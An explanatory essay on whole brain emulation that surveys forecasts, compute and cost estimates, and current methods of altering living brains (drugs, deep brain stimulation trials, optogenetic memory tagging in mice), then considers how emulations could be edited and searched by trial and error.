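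### Forecasts and what they count as success

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, told a conference audience that an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Nobody has built one. The closest attempt came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They had enough computing power for a simulation of that size, but they had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells.

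More recent forecasts range from 2028 to about 2125. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) used a statistical model, and *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome gave a personal estimate at the 2023 workshop, and Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on the field, gave his own estimates in the Asimov Press essay.

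| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 100,000 random scenarios | One human brain running in real time | Median 2064, if it is possible at all |
| McIntyre, at the Foresight Institute workshop | Personal judgement | An uploaded human brain | By 2028 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of neuroscientists | A human whole brain emulation | Median about 2125 |
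| Schons, for Asimov Press | Trends and conversations with experts | A human brain model, but of nobody in particular | Late 2040s |

Sandberg's model needs three things to arrive: affordable hardware, a working scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. The date in each scenario is that of the last to arrive:

$$T_{WBE} = \max(T_{hardware},\ T_{scan},\ T_{neuroscience})$$

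For each scenario, the program randomly picks how much detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. These determine when sufficient hardware becomes affordable. The program then picks a year within the next 30 for serious scanning research to begin. Developing the scanner takes about ten years, give or take ten, and the time needed for the neuroscience varies much more.

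In Sandberg's model, half of the scenarios that produce a human emulation do so between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% do so before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never become good enough. That share rose to 51% when Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, so the model is quite sensitive to its data. He calls the inputs his own guesses and advises treating the results with great caution.

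In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson mainly objected that the model has the price of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. He was commenting on an earlier version, whose median was 2059. The later version adds an alternative without a floor, and Sandberg says that using other data and curves does not drastically change his conclusions.

djbinder's estimate, explained in the cost section below, now gives a better reason to doubt the hardware dates. It puts the cost of running one emulation for a year at about $350 million at current prices, which is already within the budget Sandberg allowed. If it is roughly right, and an emulation needs no finer detail, the date will depend on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg expected less warning in that case, and many emulations at once, because cheap computers would already be available. Someone who wants to try out edits would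 need many cheap copies.

Schons makes his human forecast conditional on success with a smaller brain. He thinks a good model of a fly or larval zebrafish brain could exist in three to eight years, followed by a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he thinks costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer (the late 2060s to the late 2090s). His estimate also assumes that prices will fall. He calculates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

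Schons expects the first models to be generic, without anyone's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Such a model would be useful for studying what a drug does to a circuit, but it wouldn't contain a particular person's fear of dogs, for example, that an editor could remove. He describes transferring an individual's identity as a further step up the "speculation ladder".

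The survey's median estimates were about 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. The neuroscientists also gave a median probability of around 40% that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough for an emulation. The gap between their estimates and Schons's probably comes partly from whom he asked, since people who work on emulation tend to think it can be done. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said in an article about the 2025 report that human emulation was likely "a few decades away". This adds little independent support, because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the report.

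### How far AI could shorten the work

McIntyre's date depends on AI. He argues that transformers, the networks behind large language models, could learn the structural "language" of the brain, and he thinks a laboratory could scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million, compared with djbinder's $4 billion. At the same workshop, David Dalrymple of Oxford planned around a ten-year timeline for advanced AI. He proposed using AI to infer neurons' parameters from images of dead tissue, and checking the results on living slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish.

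Much of the work is digital. Software traces the neurons, corrects the traces, aligns the blocks and fits the models, and AI could also design better experiments. The remaining steps take place in tissue. Fixatives and stains have to soak in and gels have to set, which takes several weeks regardless of how many technicians a laboratory has. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

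djbinder asks how long the work would take if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, arrived tomorrow. The answer has three stages, mostly one after another:

1. Work out how neurons respond and learn, in 3 to 12 months. This needs at least two batches of cultured neurons, one to find the rules and one to check them.
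2. Scan and emulate a mouse, then compare its behaviour with a real one, in 2 to 4 months.
3. Scan a human brain, in 2 to 4 months.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder thinks the work could take about six months if computer simulations can mostly replace the experiments on neurons, everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. But djbinder thinks more than a year is more realistic.

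The first stage is the hardest to predict because nobody knows how many measurements it needs. Each measurement requires growing a neuron, stimulating it, waiting, and then destroying it to see what changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, but 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan. Molecular simulations could replace some of these measurements, though a simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could lower that cost, but they wouldn't shorten the months a real neuron takes to mature.

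A year could be too short, because a few months of testing would not reveal a learning rule that slowly distorts a personality. It could also be too long, because the case against a radically better scanner relies on known methods, and djbinder admits to not trying very hard to work out what a superintelligence might invent. The sharpest known method for living brains resolves about a thousandth of a millimetre, and only in the outermost millimetre of tissue. McIntyre may be right that a network can learn how neurons behave from how they look, but it would presumably have to train on brains that someone had both recorded and scanned, and collecting those also involves slow work with tissue.

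Forecasts of AGI also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect it within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. If any of these forecasts except the survey's is right, AGI will probably come before a human emulation. The survey's date is close to Schons's, so djbinder's view that the two timelines barely overlap depends on expecting AGI fairly soon.

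### What an hour of emulation would cost

djbinder estimates that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, or the equivalent in other chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The calculation starts from a fairly detailed model in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Each neuron has five compartments, and each synapse temporarily strengthens or tires with use. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and at each step it performs about eight operations for every synapse:

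$$1.7\times10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times 10^{4}\ \text{steps per second} \times 8 \approx 1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

The neurons add only about 2%. An H100 can perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the emulation would need roughly 209,000 H100s. In practice, the chips would spend most of their time fetching data from memory, and djbinder estimates that the emulation would really need 400,000 to a million.

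Nearly all of that computation is wasted, because neurons in the cortex spike only about one to five times a second and at most steps nothing happens at a given synapse. A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the last update at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so at one spike a second the synapses need 800 times less computation. The saving for the whole emulation is smaller, perhaps 10 to 50 times, because the neurons still need updating at every step and the chips must still send each other spikes.

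Memory determines how many chips the emulation needs. With the extra variables for long-term learning, the synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes (3,500 terabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them takes about 44,000 chips. djbinder rounds this to 40,000, which would cost $80,000 an hour.

The lower cost estimates depend on pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses to save memory. djbinder's middle estimate of $40,000 an hour assumes moderate pruning, and the $20,000 estimate assumes heavy pruning. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after being pruned. Pruning could also make the emulation harder to edit, since some of the deleted synapses might be ones that later learning would have strengthened. Even the $80,000 estimate could be too low. If the learning variables must be stored more precisely, memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes, which takes about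 56,000 chips.

### Speed and level of detail

On djbinder's figures, an emulation could run at up to about five times real time. At real-time speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step of the simulation. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for exchanging spikes. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

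More chips would raise this speed limit, up to a point. Twice as many would roughly halve the calculation time and might let the emulation run at ten times real time, at twice the hourly price. But at a hundred times real time, each step must finish in one microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back, so extra chips would not help.

These figures are all calculated, and existing machines are far from achieving them. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, with simpler neurons and only about 600 synapses each. To reach five times real time, it would have to run 600 times faster while simulating about three times as many synapses. Asimov Press attributes its slowness mainly to communication between GPUs, and djbinder found no published benchmark for spike traffic at the scale an emulation would need.

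A five-compartment neuron takes about 100 times as much computation as a single-point neuron, but using the simpler kind would not reduce the hardware needed by as much, because synapses fill most of the memory in either case. Asimov Press suggests 20,000 GPUs for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, the same as djbinder's middle estimate for more detailed ones.

Engineers might be able to make a much smaller model by training a neural network to imitate the emulation. djbinder cites one estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match what a brain does. Even after the savings, the emulation needs several hundred times as many. But the network might have no synapses that correspond to those in the original brain, and djbinder is unsure that it would stay faithful over months or years.

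More detailed simulations quickly become impractical. djbinder describes a simulation of about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took about 2,400 processor-core-hours. Doing so in real time would take 864,000 cores, even if they could divide the work perfectly. In Sandberg's model, an emulation that has to represent individual proteins throughout the brain is unlikely ever to be feasible. An editor testing a new drug could therefore simulate its molecular effects only in small parts of the brain, and would have to simplify them everywhere else.

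At these prices, undoing an edit is cheap compared with testing one. Storing a 3.5-petabyte snapshot to restore from would cost about $70,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, less than running the emulation for two hours. Testing 30 settings for the excitability of one area of cortex, each on a separate copy run for four hours, would cost about $4.8 million at the middle estimate. Watching one copy for a year of its life, to see whether its patience or loyalties had changed, would cost about $70 million even at five times real time.

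The supply of chips, as well as money, would limit a large search. djbinder estimates the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if they were used for nothing else. The million copies imagined earlier, testing one synapse after another, would need 500 times as many chips.

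## How far a living brain can be edited

Estimates of the effort needed to edit an emulation are projections, but doctors and neuroscientists already alter living brains. Doctors mostly use drugs and occasionally electrodes. In mice, researchers have altered individual synapses.

### Drugs, and an attempt to aim one at a memory

The main obstacle to editing a brain with drugs is making the change in only the right cells, because a drug goes wherever the blood takes it. Fluoxetine (Prozac) blocks the protein that clears away the neurotransmitter serotonin. It does this in every part of the brain that uses serotonin, and also in the gut, which is probably why it often causes nausea. In *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Krystal, Chang and colleagues write that depression treatments usually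 take four to eight weeks to work, and that a third of patients do not respond to any of four drugs.

Some psychologists hoped to use propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that blocks some effects of the stress chemical noradrenaline, to target memories more precisely. Animal experiments suggest that recalling a memory can make it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again in a process called reconsolidation. A drug that disrupts this process should weaken the memory just recalled and leave others alone, even though the drug reaches the whole brain.

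*Beyond extinction* (Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet, 2009) reported that the drug propranolol seemed to remove a learned fear without erasing the memory of what had happened. Volunteers learned to expect an electric shock when they saw a certain picture of a spider. The next day they took propranolol or a placebo and looked at the picture once, without a shock. On the third day the picture no longer made the propranolol group startle more than usual, though they still knew it had come with shocks.

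Later attempts were less encouraging. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) found no reduction in fear with a similar procedure, and Chalkia and colleagues (2019) found an effect on the day participants took the drug, but it did not last. Wood and colleagues (2015) ran three studies in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and all three were negative. But in a trial by Brunet and colleagues (2018), patients who recalled their trauma in weekly sessions improved more on propranolol than on a placebo.

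No scanner can show whether recalling a memory has made it unstable, so when a drug fails to change a memory, experimenters cannot tell whether the drug didn't work or the memory never became unstable. This also makes the theory hard to refute.

### One target for every patient

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses through electrodes that a surgeon places deep in the brain. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. In early studies of DBS for depression, surgeons put electrodes in the white matter of the subcallosal cingulate, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. The results looked very good, with about half the patients responding at six months, but everyone in those studies knew the device was on.

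*Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer and colleagues, 2017) reports the BROADEN trial, which compared the stimulation with a sham in 90 patients whose depression had persisted through at least four treatments. Experts used the same anatomical landmarks to choose the target on each patient's MRI scan, and all 90 patients had the operation. Two weeks later, a computer assigned 60 of them to have the device on for six months and 30 to have it off. Neither the patients nor the people rating them knew who was in which group. Patients counted as responders if their depression scores fell by at least 40%, averaged over months four to six.

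Twelve of the 60 patients who received stimulation responded (20%), as did five of the 30 in the sham group (17%). At the sham group's rate, ten of the 60 would have responded without stimulation, so it may have added about two responders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial stopped at less than half its planned 201 patients. Seven patients had serious complications from the device or the surgery.

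Doctors in the trial could adjust the stimulation very little. They started at 4 milliamps and, if a patient was not improving, could go up to 6, then to 8, then switch on a second contact. They had to wait weeks between changes and could make none after the tenth week, so a patient tried at most four settings in six months. Many patients improved later, when everyone had stimulation and doctors could adjust it more freely, but by then there was no sham group to compare them with.

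Holtzheimer and colleagues suggest that their patients had been ill for longer than those in earlier studies, and that choosing the target from each patient's own nerve fibres might have worked better. A study from October 2026, covered in UA.News' *Sustained improvement with DBS linked to stimulation of three pathways*, gives the second explanation some support. It pooled several groups of patients, including those in BROADEN, and found that lasting improvement was associated with stimulation of three particular bundles of fibres. At different centres, patients who had not responded after two years tended to have electrodes whose current missed one of the bundles on the left side. The researchers did not test whether moving the electrodes would help.

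The surgeons could place an electrode where they wanted it, so the main obstacle was that nobody knew exactly where it should go. Krystal and colleagues also list a trial with a result similar to BROADEN's, a sham-controlled study of 29 patients that targeted a different region, the ventral capsule, and got response rates of 20% with stimulation and 14% without.

### Searching for the target in each patient

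The newer approach is to search each patient's brain for a place to stimulate. In UCSF's PRESIDIO study, surgeons temporarily implant ten thin electrodes with 16 contacts each. For ten days, the team stimulates one place after another and tracks the patient's mood, looking for a spot where stimulation helps at once and a brain signal that rises when symptoms are bad. A permanent device then monitors that signal and stimulates only when it crosses a threshold, a method engineers call closed-loop stimulation.

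The study depends on stimulation having immediate effects. If it lifts a patient's mood within minutes, doctors can try dozens of settings in the time BROADEN took to try one. Krystal and colleagues say immediate effects occur, but their slides list six patients and give no outcome figures. A setting that feels good for ten minutes may also not keep working over a year.

Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled a closed-loop brain implant called DeepAxtiv on 24 November 2026. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), the team says that all six of its patients responded within one to eight weeks and five went into remission. In one case, doctors tested nine regions on each side of the brain before choosing a target. The team compares its results with an international average response rate of 54% for deep brain stimulation in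 depression.

If the true rate were 54%, six out of six would happen by luck about once in 40 trials. Something besides luck probably helped, but it could have been the selection of patients or the raters' hopes. The trial had no control group, the team has not published a paper, and its leader founded the company that will sell the device. Inside BCI points to better evidence from a single patient. Her symptoms changed markedly when doctors switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on, though there is no sign that she was unaware of the switch.

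A larger study in Shanghai used the same general target in all 26 patients and tailored the settings to each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* that 13 patients responded and nine of those went into remission, again while everyone knew the device was on. A blinded comparison of two weeks of stimulation with two weeks of sham followed, but its results are to be published separately.

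Wang and colleagues add a way to predict who will benefit. In 17 patients, they recorded slow electrical rhythms near the target around the time of surgery. Patients with weaker rhythms had improved more three months later, and the strength of the rhythm accounted for about 55% of the variation in improvement. That share will probably fall in a new group, because they found the signal and measured its accuracy in the same few people. Doctors could use the signal to select patients, but not to work out how to help the 13 who did not respond.

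Gizmodo reports on a man whose doctors placed electrodes on the surface of his brain, guided by a map of his own brain networks, and adjusted the current based on what he told them. He felt joy for the first time in decades, and the relief has lasted up to two years. This is a single case, described in a preprint. Blinded tests of individual targeting have begun for a different illness, obsessive compulsive disorder. *Stereo-encephalography-guided multi-lead deep brain stimulation for treatment-refractory obsessive compulsive disorder* (Seilheimer, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised crossover trial that is still under way.

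All of these teams still have trouble choosing which change to make, although they now have a method for narrowing the options. The method is coarse, since PRESIDIO's 160 contacts average one for every 540 million neurons.

### How researchers tag a memory

In mice, researchers can use optogenetics to manipulate the cells that took part in a particular experience. Shiu and colleagues used the same technique to test their fly model.

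A neuron that has just been very active switches on a gene called c-fos. *Orchestrated ensemble activities constitute a hippocampal memory engram* explains how experimenters use this to "tag" the neurons that are active during a single experience. They breed mice in which c-fos also triggers production of a second protein, tTA, and they use a virus to add a gene that tTA can switch on. That gene makes a light-sensitive channel, so a flash of blue light will fire any neuron that has it. Doxycycline, an antibiotic, stops tTA from working, so no cells acquire the channel while the mice are on the drug. When the experimenters take the mice off it for the chosen experience, the neurons that are active at the time become light-sensitive.

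Ramirez and colleagues (2013) used tagging to make mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. Members of the team describe the experiment in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*:

1. Off doxycycline, the mice explored a harmless box, A. This tagged the active cells in part of the hippocampus, a region that stores memories of places.
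2. Back on doxycycline, the mice received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light fired the cells from box A.
3. When they returned to box A, the mice froze, which is what frightened mice do. In a new box, C, they froze much less, so they had not simply become nervous of boxes.

This was only partly an edit. The light bypassed the mouse's senses, but the shock was real. The experimenters did not know which synapses to strengthen to link the two, so they relied on the mouse's own plasticity.

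A similar experiment that used a drug instead of light had a different result. Garner and colleagues tagged the cells that were active while mice were in box A with a receptor for an artificial drug, then gave the mice the drug together with shocks in box B. According to *Catching the engram*, these mice froze only when they were in box B and had the drug in their bodies. They had learned to fear a mixture of the two boxes. Garner's team had tagged active cells across much of the brain, including the cortex, while Ramirez's team had tagged them only in one part of the hippocampus. The drug also keeps cells active for far longer than a flash of light does. Either difference, or both, could explain why the mice formed different memories.

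The method also works outside the hippocampus. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* reports a false fear of the same kind, made through tagged cells towards the back of the cortex. But most of what the field has learned comes from studying fear, as *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* points out. One reason is that freezing is easy to measure.

### A memory without the experience

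Vetere and colleagues (2019) removed the shock as well. Each type of smell receptor in a mouse's nose signals to its own small clusters in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell. The team used light to stimulate the cluster for acetophenone, a sweet-smelling chemical, while also stimulating nerve fibres that carry either punishment or reward signals to a region deep in the brain. Afterwards, the mice avoided or approached acetophenone, depending on which fibres the team had stimulated. During training, they had not smelled the chemical or experienced anything painful or pleasant.

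Other work supports the basic method. In *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, researchers used light to activate an acetophenone cluster while mice ate a sugary, fatty pellet. These mice then preferred the side of a chamber that smelled of acetophenone, but mice without the light-sensitive protein had no preference. *Maggot Instructor* cites an experiment that created a similar artificial memory in fly larvae. After one type of smell neuron was activated together with the neurons that signal reward, the larvae favoured the matching odour.

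Vetere's team did not need to tag cells, because decades of anatomy had shown that the cluster for a given receptor is in nearly the same place in every mouse. As far as anyone knows, a memory of being bitten by a dog in a certain street has no standard place in the brain, so the obstacle for richer memories is choosing which cells to stimulate. The memory in Vetere's experiment was also about as simple as a memory can be, with one value attached to one smell. As in Ramirez's experiment, the mouse's own learning changed the synapses.

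### Erasing a skill

Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) changed synapses directly. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, and larger spines generally have stronger synapses. When a mouse learns, some spines grow and new ones appear.

The team built a protein, AS-PaRac1, that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. *Multi-Scale Understanding of NMDA Receptor Function in Schizophrenia* reports that marked spines shrank sharply, while unmarked ones right beside them did not change.

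Mice with the protein learned to balance on a rotating rod. The experimenters then shone light on the motor cortex, and the mice lost the skill. Their performance on a task they had learned earlier was unaffected, according to *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*. No drug or electrode has been this precise.

*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light erased the skill when applied immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later. Spines also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to the training. The team's explanation is that by the second day the protein mostly marked spines that had changed for those other reasons, so the light no longer targeted the memory.

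The protein also cannot enlarge spines, and nobody can restore the ones it has shrunk. The obstacle in this experiment was undoing the edit, since a mouse that had lost the wrong skill would have had to learn it again.

### Memories that formed before the tag

All the experiments that singled out a learned memory depended on preparation. The mice carried the extra genes before the experience, and the experimenters marked the memory during it or very soon after. That is the only time the memory is easy to find, because the cells storing it are also the ones that are active.

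None of this helps with a fear that began twenty years ago, because the cells involved were not tagged and adding the genes now would not show which cells were active then. An experimenter could tag cells while the person looks at dogs and remembers the bite. That would probably catch some of the original cells, along with cells for the room, the experimenter's voice and everything else going on at the time. In mice, the cells active during recall overlap with those from the original learning more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

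A tag also marks whole cells, and a cell takes part in many memories. AS-PaRac1 is more precise because it marks synapses, but the mark lasts only about a day.

### Editing genes

Gene editing is extremely precise in changing DNA but much less precise in changing minds. In *In vivo prime editing rescues alternating hemiplegia of childhood in mice*, Sousa and colleagues (2025) used a virus to carry editing machinery into the brains of mice with mutations that cause a severe childhood movement disorder. The treated mice moved better, had fewer attacks and lived much longer. Choosing the edit was easy because geneticists already knew which DNA letter was wrong. The obstacle was making the edit, which corrected only up to 48% of the DNA copies in samples of cortex.

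By contrast, thousands of genes have small effects on personality, and most of them act largely while the brain is growing. Correcting a gene in an adult would not rebuild the wiring that the old version produced. Genes also do not store individual memories, such as a memory of a dog.

In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda and colleagues (2025) came closer to editing memory by combining gene editing with cell tagging. They left the DNA sequence alone and changed how active a gene called Arc was in tagged hippocampal cells. Synapses need Arc in order to change. Turning the gene down weakened a fear memory, and turning it up strengthened one. The method worked on memories that were already several days old, and the team could reverse the effect in the same animal. This is the closest anyone has come so far to adjusting a memory's strength at will in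 a living brain. The method still needs cells tagged during learning, and its weak point is precision, because it presumably also affects whatever else those cells store.

### Skull, light and the immune system

A person who wanted any of the mouse treatments would need surgery, a virus and an optical fibre. Opening the skull is the smallest problem, because surgeons do it routinely. But every electrode or fibre pushes through brain tissue and carries some risk of bleeding and infection.

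Light is harder to deal with because brain tissue scatters it. Blue light from a fibre loses most of its strength within about a millimetre. In a mouse, that is far enough to reach a useful part of the hippocampus, and the motor cortex is at the surface. In a human, the amygdala, which is important for fear, lies several centimetres deep. If each fibre lit one cubic millimetre, reaching the whole human brain would take about 1.2 million fibres, which would displace most of the tissue. Scattering also limits the sharpest imaging of living brains to the outermost millimetre.

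The immune system reacts to most of the tools used to edit a living brain. Glial cells wrap implanted electrodes in scar tissue, which makes it harder to stimulate or record through them. Viruses that carry genes into the brain can cause inflammation, and after one dose the body often makes antibodies that block another dose of the same virus, so a second attempt may not be possible. The light-sensitive channels come from algae, and human immune cells might attack neurons that contain them.

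The other difficulty is reversing an edit. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, a review, calls DBS "completely reversible", but this is more clearly true of the current, which a doctor can switch off in a second, than of the brain. *Deep brain stimulation induces white matter remodeling and functional changes* (2026) found that stimulating the same region as in BROADEN increased the insulation around nerve fibres in a nearby bundle and changed how distant parts of the brain worked together. Those changes may be part of how the treatment helps, but there is no reason to expect them to vanish when the current stops, and doctors have no earlier copy of the patient's brain to restore.

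## What direct access to an emulation adds

Unlike a doctor treating a biological brain, someone editing an emulation could return to a copy saved before the edit, because saving and reloading a program's complete state is routine. Working in software would also change the other steps of an edit, some much more than others.

### Reading and writing

A program that runs an emulation holds the value of every variable in the model, so reading one requires no surgery and doesn't disturb the emulation. Storing the readings is harder. If the model's state takes up 3.5 petabytes and the emulation runs at 10,000 steps a second, a full log would take 35 exabytes for each second of emulated time. Logging only the spikes, at eight bytes each and one spike per neuron per second, would still take about 59 petabytes a day.

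An editor could save one snapshot, along with the inputs and any random numbers the model used, and rerun the emulation from there to re-examine a moment. This works only if the program adds numbers in the same order each time, because rounding errors depend on the order. Programs that run across thousands of chips often change the order from one run to the next.

Reruns would help find the cells involved in the fear of dogs, because tagging in a living person also catches cells that respond to other things in the room. An editor could restore an emulation to the same instant twice, show it a dog the first time and a cat the second, keep everything else the same, and compare which neurons fired. The difference would still include cells that respond to how dogs look, so this would only narrow the search.

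The forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* lists changes an engineer could make to an emulation. A program could fire any group of neurons with any relative timing, change how much neurotransmitter they release, or give cells patterns of receptors that never occur in nature. It could also remove or add tissue. Adding tissue to a living brain is very difficult, even if technicians grow the new neurons from the patient's own skin cells to avoid rejection. The new tissue needs a blood supply, and somebody would have to weave its long axons through the existing white matter.

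### Bostrom's two examples

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom lists adding neurons to a cortical area alongside changing how excitable they are, as if the two were equally easy to try. Changing excitability is simple. In the fly model, a few lines of code would raise the threshold of every neuron in the area from −45 to −44 millivolts.

Adding neurons takes more decisions. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and one widely used map divides it into 360 areas, or roughly 45 million neurons per area. Enlarging one area by ten per cent would add about 4.5 million. At the brain's average of about 2,000 outgoing synapses per neuron, these would need nine billion outgoing connections and about as many incoming ones. The editor has to choose what each connection links to and how strong it is, and Bostrom does not explain how to make those choices.

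One way to add neurons would be to duplicate existing ones. Each copy gets the original's inputs, and the editor halves the strength of both neurons' outgoing synapses, so the area computes what it did before. The two neurons also need slightly different starting values, or they would keep receiving the same signals and learning the same things. If this worked, the emulation would behave almost normally on the first day, and any benefit would appear only as it learned to use the extra cells, perhaps over months. Bostrom is right that the change would be easy to make, but finding out whether it helped could take much longer.

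### Copies as controls

The BROADEN trial of deep brain stimulation had to compare 60 patients with 30 others, who had different histories and probably different causes of depression. With an emulation, an editor could compare an edited copy with an unedited one started from the same snapshot, without having to tell either which it was.

Comparing one edited copy with one unedited copy would not be enough. Small differences in a network of neurons tend to grow, so a single neuron firing at a slightly different time might lead to different thoughts later in the day, and the two copies would diverge even if the edit did nothing of interest. The editor would need to run several copies of each kind, with different random numbers, to see how far they diverge on their own.

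A statistical rule of thumb gives the number of subjects needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the effect divided by the spread of results within a group. If a treatment's effect is a fifth of the spread among patients, $d$ is 0.2 and each group needs 400 people. If copies of one person varied only a quarter as much as patients do, which is a guess, $d$ would rise to 0.8 and 25 copies per group would be enough.

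Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, accepts that some improvements found by experimenting on copies of one person might depend on that person's quirks and fail in unrelated emulations.

Snapshots also let an editor undo a change without understanding what it did, but someone has to decide to restore one. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes an upload that deals with the stress of its friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive, and afterwards it might not want the delusion removed. An emulation that edits itself would therefore be wise to give someone else the snapshot and the authority to restore it.

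### Edits that need little target knowledge

Restoring a snapshot can serve as an edit. Sotala mentions that boredom and fatigue in an upload could be dealt with by editing out their neural effects, which requires knowing what those are, or by replacing the tired upload with a snapshot of its rested self. Restoring the snapshot requires no neuroscience, but the rested copy doesn't remember the work.

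Shulman suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. Drugs are the most promising of these because doctors already know roughly what many of them do to people. To imitate fluoxetine in an emulation that includes serotonin, the editor would make the model clear serotonin more slowly. The editor could limit the virtual drug to one brain region, keep it out of any virtual gut, and stop it instantly.

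Silencing a region is even simpler, since the program just discards the region's spikes. Neurologists have recorded for well over a century what people lose when a stroke or injury destroys a particular part of the brain. A few people have lost the amygdala on both sides to disease, and the best-studied of them shows hardly any fear of snakes, spiders or being robbed. Silencing an emulation's amygdala might well cure its fear of dogs, but it would probably also remove its caution around dogs that growl.

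In both cases the editor relies on what medicine has already learned about what to change. Where medicine has no answer, the editor can try changes blindly and keep whatever works.

### Trial and error as an algorithm

Shulman proposes subjecting "thousands or millions of copies" of an emulation to different educational methods and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. He would treat changes to the software similarly. As an algorithm, the search looks like this:

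1. Vary. Make 1,000 copies of one snapshot and alter each in a different way, for example by making one cortical area slightly more or less excitable.
2. Run. Let each copy live through the same day.
3. Score. Give every copy the same tests.
4. Keep. Save the best few and delete the rest.
5. Repeat. Make new variants of the survivors.

The loop doesn't require anyone to know why a change works. Shulman expects most altered emulations to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and he regards the ability to delete them as essential because it frees the computers for new attempts. If emulations have moral standing, deleting them may amount to killing them.

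A search needs many copies, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the variants' scores follow a bell curve, and the average edit lowers the score by two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The best of ten variants will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average variant, which is still worse than the unedited original. The best of 1,000 will score about 3.2 above the average variant, or 1.2 above the original. Testing 10,000 takes ten times as much work and adds only another 0.6.

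Splitting the 1,000 runs into five rounds of 200 variants is a better use of the money. Each round improves on the previous round's winner by about 0.7, for a total of nearly 4. This assumes that later rounds find improvements as easily as the first, which probably wouldn't stay true for long.

Luck is a bigger problem, because if half of the variation in scores is noise, the best of 1,000 variants is really about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average variant. That makes it worse than the original, even though it scored higher. An editor would have to retest the top 20 or so before concluding that any of them is an improvement.

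### What a search would cost

An emulation running at five times real time gets through a subjective day in 4.8 hours. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which comes to $96,000 to $384,000 per variant. One round of the loop with 1,000 variants would therefore cost $96 million to $384 million.

At the middle estimate of 20,000 H100s per emulation, running all 1,000 at once would take 20 million chips, half the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. With 1% of that stock, the editor could run 20 emulations at a time and finish the round in ten days.

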